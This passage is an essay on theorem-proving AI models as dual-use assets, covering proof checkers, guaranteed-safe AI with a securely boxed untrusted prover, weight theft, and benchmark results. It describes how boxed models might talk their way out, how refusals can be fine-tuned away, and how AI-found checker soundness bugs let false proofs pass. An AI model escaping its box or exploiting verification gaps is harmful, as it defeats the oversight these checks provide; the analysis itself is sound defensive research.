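# Theorem-proving AI models as dual-use assets: theft, misuse and the value of checked proofs

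## How a proof checker lets people use an AI they do not trust

A theorem-proving AI model, or prover, writes formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments in a language so strict that a computer program can confirm every step. Mathematicians use provers to settle open problems. AI safety researchers want to use them to prove that a piece of software, a controller for machinery or another AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm. A prover strong enough to do this would also be dual-use, meaning that it could serve harmful purposes without substantial change, because the skill needed to prove software safe also helps with finding flaws in it. Thieves can also copy a model. People can still use a prover they do not trust, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules and axioms.

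### What a proof checker does

Take the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. A common formal definition builds the counting numbers from 0 and an operation S, "the next number after", so that 1 is short for S(0) and 2 is short for S(S(0)). Two rules define addition. Rule A is n + 0 = n, and rule B is n + S(m) = S(n + m). A formal proof then runs:

```
1 + 1 = S(0) + S(0)     (definition of 1)
      = S(S(0) + 0)     (rule B)
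      = S(S(0))         (rule A)
      = 2               (definition of 2)
```

The checker compares symbols line by line, using no information about who wrote the proof or why. It confirms that rule B, with S(0) for n and 0 for m, turns the first expression into the next one, then moves on. If the last line had ended in 3, which is short for S(S(S(0))), the comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof.

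Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings of length 100. Each further symbol multiplies that number by ten but gives the checker just one more symbol to read. A complete checker for Metamath, one of the older formal proof languages, takes 300 lines of Python code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

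Checking a proof remains much easier than finding one, even when the proof is very large. Lean is a programming language for formal proofs, and Mathlib is a library of mathematics built by its users over years. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, Lean's official checker checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked for months with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in November 2026 as some 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and there was no paper for a human to read. The Lean and Mathlib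 communities certified the result the next day, which they could do without understanding the argument.

They still had to look at a few other things, which matter more when the author is a machine. One is whether the formal statement means what people think it means, since a flawless proof of the wrong theorem is worthless. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a procedure for high-stakes cases. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer), exports it, replays it through the checker outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the person wrote. People still have to trust the logic itself, the checker, the tool, the sandbox and the person's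 statement.

The checker can itself have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a second checker for Lean written from scratch, argues that ordinary testing is a poor defence because bugs that let a false theorem through are rare and tend to be in places the developer did not think to test. Independent checkers help because they are unlikely to all share the same bug. The Arena now lists more than thirty checkers and runs each on 97 invalid proofs. The official checker rejects all 97, while a few of the others accept some.

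### Guaranteed-safe AI

A theorem about a machine, unlike one about numbers, needs a description of the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for such theorems with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Suppose an AI system controls the batteries in one region of a power grid. Every four seconds it decides how much power they take in or give out. The grid's alternating current should stay close to 50 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency drops, and if it drops far enough, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and the region may black out.

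The world model is a mathematical description of how the controller and its surroundings behave. Here it would include equations for how the frequency responds to a gap between supply and demand, along with the limits of the batteries, the ways demand can change, and which power lines may fail. It only needs to describe what affects safety. Nobody can predict exactly when people will switch on their kettles, so for human behaviour Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours and that the proof hold for all of them.

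The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next hour. How much risk to accept is a social question, and under the framework people would ideally settle it by deliberating together.

The verifier shows that the controller meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee, and higher levels include various kinds of testing. Level 9 provides a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the model, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to follow. Strong guarantees start at level 8. The researchers think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people then have to understand only the checker.

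The world model may be wrong, so the framework includes that uncertainty in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller meets its specification over n steps of the model, then the controller should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The battery controller takes 21,600 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 97.9% for a day, so the controller could fail on roughly one day in fifty. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but people still have to estimate ε through measurement and judgement, because a proof checker cannot supply it.

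### The form of the guarantee

The best-known attempt to build such a system is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its founding document, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from a complaint about testing. Developers try a model on a finite set of questions, or have skilled people provoke it into bad answers. If they find a problem, they have learned something. If they find none, they have learned rather little, since users will put the model into situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple wants a guarantee of this form instead:

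∀ C ∈ I : E[ the trajectory from C is unsafe ] ≤ p

C is one starting condition, such as the demand on the grid, the charge in each battery and the lines out of service at six this evening. I is the set of all starting conditions that the guarantee covers. It can be infinite, since a battery's charge can take any value within a range. The sign ∀ means "for every", and ∈ means "in". A trajectory is the whole course of events that follows once the controller is running. The safety specification assigns it a 1 if it is unsafe and a 0 if it is not. E is the average of that number over all the chance events in the world model. Because the number is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1. The line therefore means that, from every starting condition in the set, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p.

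The words "for every" mean that the bound has to hold separately for each condition in I. A test on ten thousand simulated evenings yields an average, which can hide one dangerous combination of low batteries and a broken line. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside I.

How can a finite proof cover infinitely many starting conditions? One standard method uses a function B that assigns every state of the grid a score of zero or more. Three things must hold:

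- B is at most p in every starting condition in I.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state that is not yet unsafe, the average score after the next step is no higher than the score now.

To prove the bound, we end each run as soon as the grid enters an unsafe state. The average score starts at p or less and never rises. Let q be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Every run that reaches an unsafe state has a final score of at least 1, so these runs contribute at least q to the average. The other runs contribute at least 0, so the average is at least q. Hence q ≤ p.

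A function like B is an example of a proof certificate, extra information supplied with an answer that lets a simple program confirm the answer is correct. Dalrymple lists such functions among the certificates the programme might use. Finding a B for a real grid could be extremely difficult. Checking the three conditions also takes real computation, because the states form a continuous range, but the task is well defined and needs no ingenuity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann discusses nearly the same case. A conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, but AI could learn a certificate from data, and the checker could remain small.

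### The boxed prover

The intended workflow uses AI models of very different strength. Roughly human-level models help experts write the world model and the safety specification. These models extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, and propose corrections, and people review every change. Dalrymple caps the strength of these models, which makes sense because no program can confirm that a set of equations matches a real grid or that a specification captures what the public wants. People have to judge that, and they should not be judging the work of a model far cleverer than they are.

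A much stronger model, possibly far beyond human ability, searches for a controller and its certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for research teams, describes this model as unsafe to deploy directly but able to do this work if "securely boxed", or shut off from the outside world. Its output goes to the proof checker. If the certificate fails, the verification software can return a counterexample, a concrete case in which the claimed property does not hold, such as batteries at 8% charge when a particular line fails. Developers can feed the case back into training and try again. If the certificate passes, the operator installs the controller, and the model that produced it stays boxed. Ideally, the operator also installs a monitor that watches for signs that the real grid no longer matches the world model, and a simpler backup controller to take over if that happens.

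Earlier proposals for confining a dangerous AI mostly restricted the channel through which it could communicate. A familiar objection is that a clever enough system could talk its way out or hide something harmful in its advice. Dalrymple and colleagues instead rely on formal verification of whatever the AI produces. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was trained or whether people can understand its inner workings. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise hold that people can validate such proofs whether or not the goals of the AI that wrote them match human ones. The checker stops false proofs, but checking doesn't ensure that the AI will find true ones, and Ammann concedes that AI's usefulness in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

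ARIA no longer plans to build the prover. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. The agency cancelled the £18 million award and moved the money into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. A small trusted checker would still check the work of a strong searcher, but the searcher is now more likely to be an AI company's general-purpose model.

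Such a model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run and alter the model. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a narrower set of examples and so changes what it is good at or what it will refuse to do. ARIA's original workflow would have fine-tuned several copies of one model for the different jobs. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and it doesn't require access to the other's weights.

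The checker screens only what passes from the prover to the power grid. It would not stop someone from stealing the prover, or people with access from using it for other purposes, which is part of why ARIA wanted the prover's developers to meet unusually high standards of security.

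## What a proof still guarantees after the model behind it is stolen

Suppose a grid operator installs a battery controller with a checked proof, and a month later thieves copy the weights of the prover that wrote the proof. The theorem has the form "in world model W, controller C meets specification S", which doesn't refer to the prover. The theft doesn't change W, C, S or the proof that connects them, so the theorem still holds.

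For the same reason, the theorem does not limit what the prover can be used for elsewhere. The thieves can use their copy to find flaws in a hospital's software, and the proof about the batteries does nothing to prevent that. A stolen prover is no less dangerous for having written many valid safety proofs.

Intruders who can copy weights may also be able to alter files, such as by replacing the controller with their own. Tegmark and Omohundro favour proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with its proof so that whoever installs it can rerun the checker. The replacement controller would then need its own valid proof to pass. The operator would still have to protect the specification and the checker from the intruders.

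Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and build hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the hardware's rules. That could restrain even a stolen model. But ordinary chips would still run the model, so Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that binds every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware.

### Guarantees that hold for every input

A firewall is a program that sits between a network and the computers behind it. It passes or drops each packet, a small unit of data, according to a list of rules. A theorem about a simple firewall might read:

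for every packet p: the firewall passes p exactly when the rules allow p

A typical packet holds up to 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are more than 2^12,000 possible packets, and the theorem covers them all. An attacker with a stolen prover therefore gains nothing by choosing packets cleverly. The theorem doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is, so its guarantee survives the theft about as well as any guarantee can.

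Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of this kind for the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 functions that testers normally bombard with random inputs to find crashes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux. A thief with a copy of Claude could not find a 10 MB file that crashes one of these functions on a machine that behaves like the model. The thief would have a better chance with larger files, other functions or other processors.

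The proof about the firewall has similar gaps. If the firewall's rules allow web traffic and the web server behind it has a flaw, an attacker may use a stolen prover to find the flaw. The attacker could then break into the network with packets that the firewall correctly allows, even though the theorem still holds.

### Effects that the proof leaves out

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a search of this sort, carried out on a verified program in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written the program, a file compressor called lean-zip, in Lean. They had also proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A researcher deleted the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and left a Claude agent to attack the program over a weekend. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which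 are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours and some 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

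The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates that sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2^64 − 1. When n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime therefore requests only 23 bytes. The program then reads far more than 23 bytes into that space and overwrites the memory beyond it. Attackers can sometimes use an error like this to take control of the machine. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that date, and every proof about a running Lean program had assumed that the runtime was correct.

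The theorem about compression was true throughout, but in one weekend, with very little human help, Claude found a weakness that the theorem didn't cover. A thief might need less time and help, because an attacker can see from published theorems which parts of a program have no proof.

World models of software often leave out time as well. A program can compute the right answer and still take slightly longer when a bit of its secret key is 1, and attackers who time enough runs can work out the key. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* list source-code checks that forbid risky patterns, such as branching on a secret value or dividing secret numbers. According to the slides, these checks do not prevent attacks on the inner workings of the processor or leaks introduced by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.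 Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, confirms that the compiler problem affects libcrux, a partly verified library of ciphers that his company develops. Compilers can turn carefully written constant-time code back into code that branches, and the company offers no formal guarantee against such leaks in the finished program. Looking for these leaks is slow expert work, and a stolen prover could probably do much of it.

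Theft creates none of these gaps. It gives more people the ability to find them, including people who will not report what they find.

### Attackers stronger than the world model assumed

The grid controller is harder to protect than the firewall because its world model has to describe people's behavior. The model may treat demand as the sum of many households acting independently, with a known chance of an unusual surge. Attackers who take over thousands of internet-connected heaters can break that assumption by switching them all on in the same second. The theorem is then still true of the model but no longer applies to the grid.

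The formula from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the controller at least a 97.9% chance of a safe day if ε, the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, was one in a million. Engineers would have estimated ε from ordinary operation, when nobody was trying to make the model fail. If attackers raise ε to one in ten thousand, the guaranteed chance of a safe day falls to about 11.5%, and if they can cause a failure whenever they like, it falls to zero.

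Designers can avoid much of this by replacing the probabilities with a worst case. Suppose the world model lets attackers switch up to 200 megawatts on or off at any moment, in any pattern, and the proof covers all of them. A thief then gains nothing from clever timing, just as an attacker gains nothing from clever packets against the firewall. The thief has to control more than 200 megawatts, which takes more than 100,000 two-kilowatt heaters.

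The 200 megawatts is still an assumption about what attackers can do. A stolen prover that is good at finding flaws in heater software makes 100,000 heaters easier to reach, so the operator should re-estimate the figure after a theft. Tegmark and Omohundro, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, want designers to model the adversary's abilities explicitly, and they treat what AI can do today as a lower bound on what future adversaries will be able to do. It seems sensible to go further and assume from the start that attackers have a prover at least as strong as the one that wrote the proof. The designers would then have already allowed for anything attackers gain from a theft. The drawback is that the controller has to be more cautious, or that nobody finds a proof.

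### Errors in the checker

A thief can also use the prover to look for bugs in the proof checker. Such a bug lets someone get a false theorem accepted, though it doesn't make a sound proof unsound. The danger is to anyone who accepts proofs from outside, for example with a software update.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, and reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped certain parts of a definition before checking them, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected. Brossard (2026) used the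 same bug in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof relied on no extra axioms.

People who had taken precautions were exposed too. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda inspected the place that the kernel skipped, but a different bug made it accept an expression that the proof had hidden there. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the exploit worked even with comparator, a tool for validating proofs from untrusted authors.

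Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and soon released corrected versions. Brossard advised anyone using Lean for security to recheck existing proofs on the repaired kernel. An operator whose prover has been stolen could likewise recheck its proofs with every current checker. Rechecking takes little compute, and a sound proof will pass again. If a proof fails, the operator learns that the controller never had the guarantee.

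De Moura said of the July case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In September the developers fixed three more soundness bugs found by AI-driven testing, according to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026). Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The bug let Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The security firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

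The longer-term repair also uses AI. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche accepts no contradictory set of definitions and theorems, if the set theory behind the proof is itself consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still corrupt con-leche's results. To reduce that risk, the team used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A forger would then probably need a separate bug for each version. Users can run a proof through several kernels with one command.

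These repairs make a forged proof much harder to pass off, even for someone with a stolen prover, but they don't rule it out, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof.

### Errors in the specification

Even a checker without bugs will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaced the exact equation with a requirement that a certain remainder be zero. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 met the requirement for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers in the test accepted the proof.

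Similar errors occur in software that people use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication. Kobeissi published this revised count in June, after Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

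The grid controller's specification covers only the frequency over the next hour, not how much charge the batteries should hold at the end of it. Attackers who can influence demand might steer the controller into draining every battery by seven in the evening while it still meets its specification. A person might never think of this attack, but someone with a stolen prover can search for it systematically. The operator can run the same search and has had the prover for longer.

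### Theorems that rest on an unproved assumption

A verified cipher usually comes with two kinds of theorem. One is that the program computes the cipher correctly. It is like the theorem about the firewall, and it survives a theft for the same reason. The other concerns whether attackers can break the cipher, and here cryptographers can nearly always prove only a conditional result. In simplified form:

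Pr[A breaks the cipher] ≤ Pr[B solves the hard problem] + δ

Pr means "the probability that", A is any attacker, and δ is a very small number. B is a program, spelled out in the proof, that runs A and uses A's successes to solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. If no program can solve the problem in a reasonable time, the right-hand side is tiny, and so is A's chance of success.

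The inequality holds for every attacker, including one with a stolen prover. But the belief that the problem is hard rests largely on many years of failed attempts to solve it, and an attacker can use the stolen prover to try again. If this turns up a fast method, the right-hand side may rise to 1. The theorem is then still true, but it gives no protection, because every probability is at most 1.

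AI has already publicly refuted one widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that every method needs time that grows exponentially in n, and many theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. An internal Claude model found the faster method that Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a proof in Lean. Every theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard" remains valid, but nobody can use it any more to conclude that the problem is hard.

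The refutation has changed very little in practice. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's paper that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

The attack that Claude found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, still takes exponential time, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that it roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits. The security of a cipher in use depends on how long the best attack takes at the chosen key length, and a theorem about growth rates isn't enough to determine that.

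ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to block his approach. According to PostQuantum (2026), the status of the assumptions behind ML-KEM had not changed, and neither paper describes a practical attack.

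That dispute was public, but a thief who found a fast method would have good reason to keep it secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* predicts that discoveries of this kind would probably stay secret. Unlike a grid operator, who would notice a blackout, the cipher's users would see nothing wrong.

Defenders can run their own copy of the prover on the same problem. According to an article that Willison (2026) quotes, the best outcome of AI's growing skill at breaking ciphers is real confidence in the problems that survive. If the defenders' copy fails, that is fairly good evidence that the stolen copy would fail too, since the two start out identical, although a thief may train the model further or run it for longer. If the defenders' copy succeeds, they can switch to another cipher to protect new messages, but thieves can still read any old ones they recorded.

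## What makes a theorem-proving model dual-use

The thieves imagined so far use their copy of the prover to search for software flaws, attack ciphers and drain batteries. A prover that could only write Lean proofs would help little with most of this. How much a theft matters therefore depends on what else the model can do, or could easily learn to do.

In practice people call a model dual-use in three different situations:

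- Harmful as it stands: the model already has the harmful ability, so a thief only has to run it.
- Harmful after modest retraining: the model lacks the ability, but someone with the weights could add it.
- Harmful as a recipe: the model itself is no danger, but its training methods, data or software would help someone build a model that is.

Retraining a stolen prover as a hacking tool counts as modest only if it takes less data, money or skill than the alternatives, such as retraining a free open-weight model. Otherwise, the thief gains nothing from the theft. A recipe is a different problem, because securing the weights does not stop others from using a method the developers have already published.

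### A small specialised prover

Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open-weight model trained to write Lean proofs. Its versions have 8 billion and 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested such provers and several general models on university mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9% of the theorems in Lean, about twice the 10.6% proved by OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4.

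The researchers also turned some of the theorems into plain-language questions with an answer to work out. GPT-5.4 got 64.2% of these right, and two earlier Goedel provers got 4.9%. When asked which known result would help with a proof, the two Goedel provers scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Hints in English made the Goedel provers worse at writing Lean proofs but helped two general models.

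A small prover that can barely answer a mathematics question in English is very unlikely to plan a break-in at a hospital, so it is not harmful as it stands.

Retraining a stolen prover for hacking doesn't look promising either. *Euclean* (2026) reports that further training on geometry raised the success rate of the 8-billion-weight Goedel-Prover-V2 on geometry problems only from 13.6% to 15.1%. The paper attributes the small gain to a shortage of examples, since the model rarely solved a geometry problem and so produced few correct proofs to learn from. Hacking is much further than geometry from what the model already knew, so a thief would probably do better to start from a free general model.

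The training recipe is more of a concern. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that automatically produces training material for provers. One AI agent writes a program, existing tools translate it into Lean, and a second agent states some properties the program should have and some it should not. A third agent must then prove or refute each statement. The first run produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate statements.

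Because Lean checks every answer, developers could use these tasks for reinforcement learning without human graders. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. But refuting a statement about a program often means finding an input that makes the program do the wrong thing, and attackers look for such inputs too. The same tasks could plausibly be used to train either a harmless prover or a dangerous bug-finder.

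### A general model with a checker

When Claude wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the prover was a general model working with Lean. Without Lean, the model could still write software, read technical documents and work for hours on its own. Such a prover needs no modification to be as harmful as the general model.

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can fine-tune a model to stop refusing. This takes much less training than teaching the model a new skill, because it can already do what it was trained to refuse.

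The recipe is mostly the software around the model, called a harness. A harness splits a problem into steps, has the work checked and calls the model many times. Someone who copies a published harness can get better proofs from any general model they can access, and possibly better results on other long tasks.

### How feedback from the checker put general models ahead

Until recently, many researchers expected specialised provers to stay ahead of general models, and they often do when a model has to write a whole proof without help. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a mathematics exam for North American undergraduates on which the median score was 2 out of 120. Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 each had 128 attempts at every problem, and neither solved any.

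They then ran Gemini in a harness called LEAP, and it solved all 12. To see roughly how the harness works, suppose the theorem is that n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n.

1. Gemini writes an argument in English and translates it into Lean. It might, for example, use a Lean command for linear arithmetic, which cannot handle a product of two unknowns.
2. Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed and what remains to be proved. Gemini revises the proof and submits it again.
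3. If this keeps failing, Gemini proposes lemmas, which are smaller theorems that would together give the result. Here they could be "if n is even, the product is even" and "if n is odd, the product is even". Gemini also writes a sketch that proves the theorem on the assumption that the lemmas are true, and Lean checks the sketch.
4. A further call to the model judges whether the lemmas are really easier than the theorem.
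5. LEAP treats each lemma as a new theorem and starts again from step 1. It keeps every lemma in a shared store, so that other parts of the search can use it.

Step 4 is necessary because Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid but not that it is useful. When Kung and colleagues removed this review, LEAP failed eight times in a row on one of the hardest problems. In one run it kept "reducing" a theorem to an identical lemma.

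General models seem to gain much more from the feedback than specialised ones. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini solved 6 with 128 separate attempts, and 11 with one attempt and up to 20 corrections. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model, went from 3 to 2. The numbers are small, but the specialised model seems to have been unable to do much with an error message.

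Those 30 problems are the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, which Kung and colleagues created to compare LEAP with other systems. One of those systems, Aristotle, has specially trained proving components and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Another, Hilbert, combines Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2. A third, Numina-Lean-Agent, is a general coding agent with access to Lean.

| System | Model that writes the Lean proofs | Putnam 2025 (of 12) | Easier half (of 30) | Harder half (of 30) |
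|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no feedback | general | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, no feedback | specialised | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hilbert | specialised, with a general model | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Aristotle | specialised, with a general model | 9 | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | general | 12 | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP | general | 12 | 25 | 17 |

Google researchers built LEAP, wrote the benchmark and ran most of the comparison, so the exact margins deserve some caution. The choice of general model also affects the scores a lot. Numina-Lean-Agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model for the Lean-IMO-Bench scores in the table. With Gemini alone, it solved 13 of the easier problems and 7 of the harder ones.

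A third system, AxiomProver, also solved all 12 Putnam problems, 8 of them within the time limit for human contestants. It is a purpose-built prover, but Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) left the technical details for a later report, so its success gives little evidence about whether a small specialised model would be enough.

### Aleph and the results of autumn 2026

Aleph Prover falls between the two kinds. The company Logical Intelligence built and fine-tuned it to verify code, but it also turned out to be very good at competition mathematics. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), by January 2026 Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam exams. In August the company reported that Aleph had solved all 672. An average proof took about six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean, and cost $74.

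Aleph also found 28 problems in the benchmark whose formal statements did not match the English ones. The company checked its corrections by hand, and the benchmark now includes them. Finding such mismatches requires understanding plain language, which the early Goedel provers seem unable to do. Aleph also specialises in code, and a prover that is good at showing why programs are correct will often detect errors in them. That brings it closer than Goedel-Prover-V2 to being harmful as it stands, even if it could not carry out an attack by itself.

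In May 2026 specialised training still gave Aleph a clear lead on harder theorems. Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph proved 14 of 41 theorems taken from research papers, compared with 7 for GPT-5.5 and 6 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

By the autumn, general models had caught up on most of the older tests. Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, ran Anthropic's Fable 5 in a harness without extra training. It proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. It also proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements from industrial software verification. The harness lets an agent hand parts of a problem to copies of itself, each with its own workspace, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

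The same system did much worse on the new tasks from Aegis, proving 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%) with half an hour for each. These tasks are closer to ordinary software. Their numbers have a fixed size and can overflow, loops change several variables at once, and a proof has to rule out every way the program might crash. Provers are still some way from verifying ordinary code on demand.

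General models also produced the year's most famous proofs. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a general model, took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results from an internal model. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

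Nobody needs a specialised model any more to get a very strong prover, though purpose-built systems still exist. One of them, Axiom's prover, led Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems in September, with 264 solved. Such rankings are getting harder to interpret because, as a user pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), the number of attempts is no longer well defined once a model can call Lean any number of times.

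The strongest general models are also closed, which makes stealing them more worthwhile. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten unpublished problems in October and asked for answers in ordinary mathematical prose. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a harness built on it solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, solved none.

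### Whether learning mathematics improves other abilities

If training in mathematics also makes a model better at coding and planning, a developer who sets out to build a prover may get a more dangerous model without intending to. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this directly. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, and trained copies of it on the same set of mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitation, from worked solutions that a larger model had written. The scores are percentages:

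| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies improved about equally in mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also got better at everything else in the table, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at coding and much worse at following instructions.

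Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models, using what they call a transferability index:

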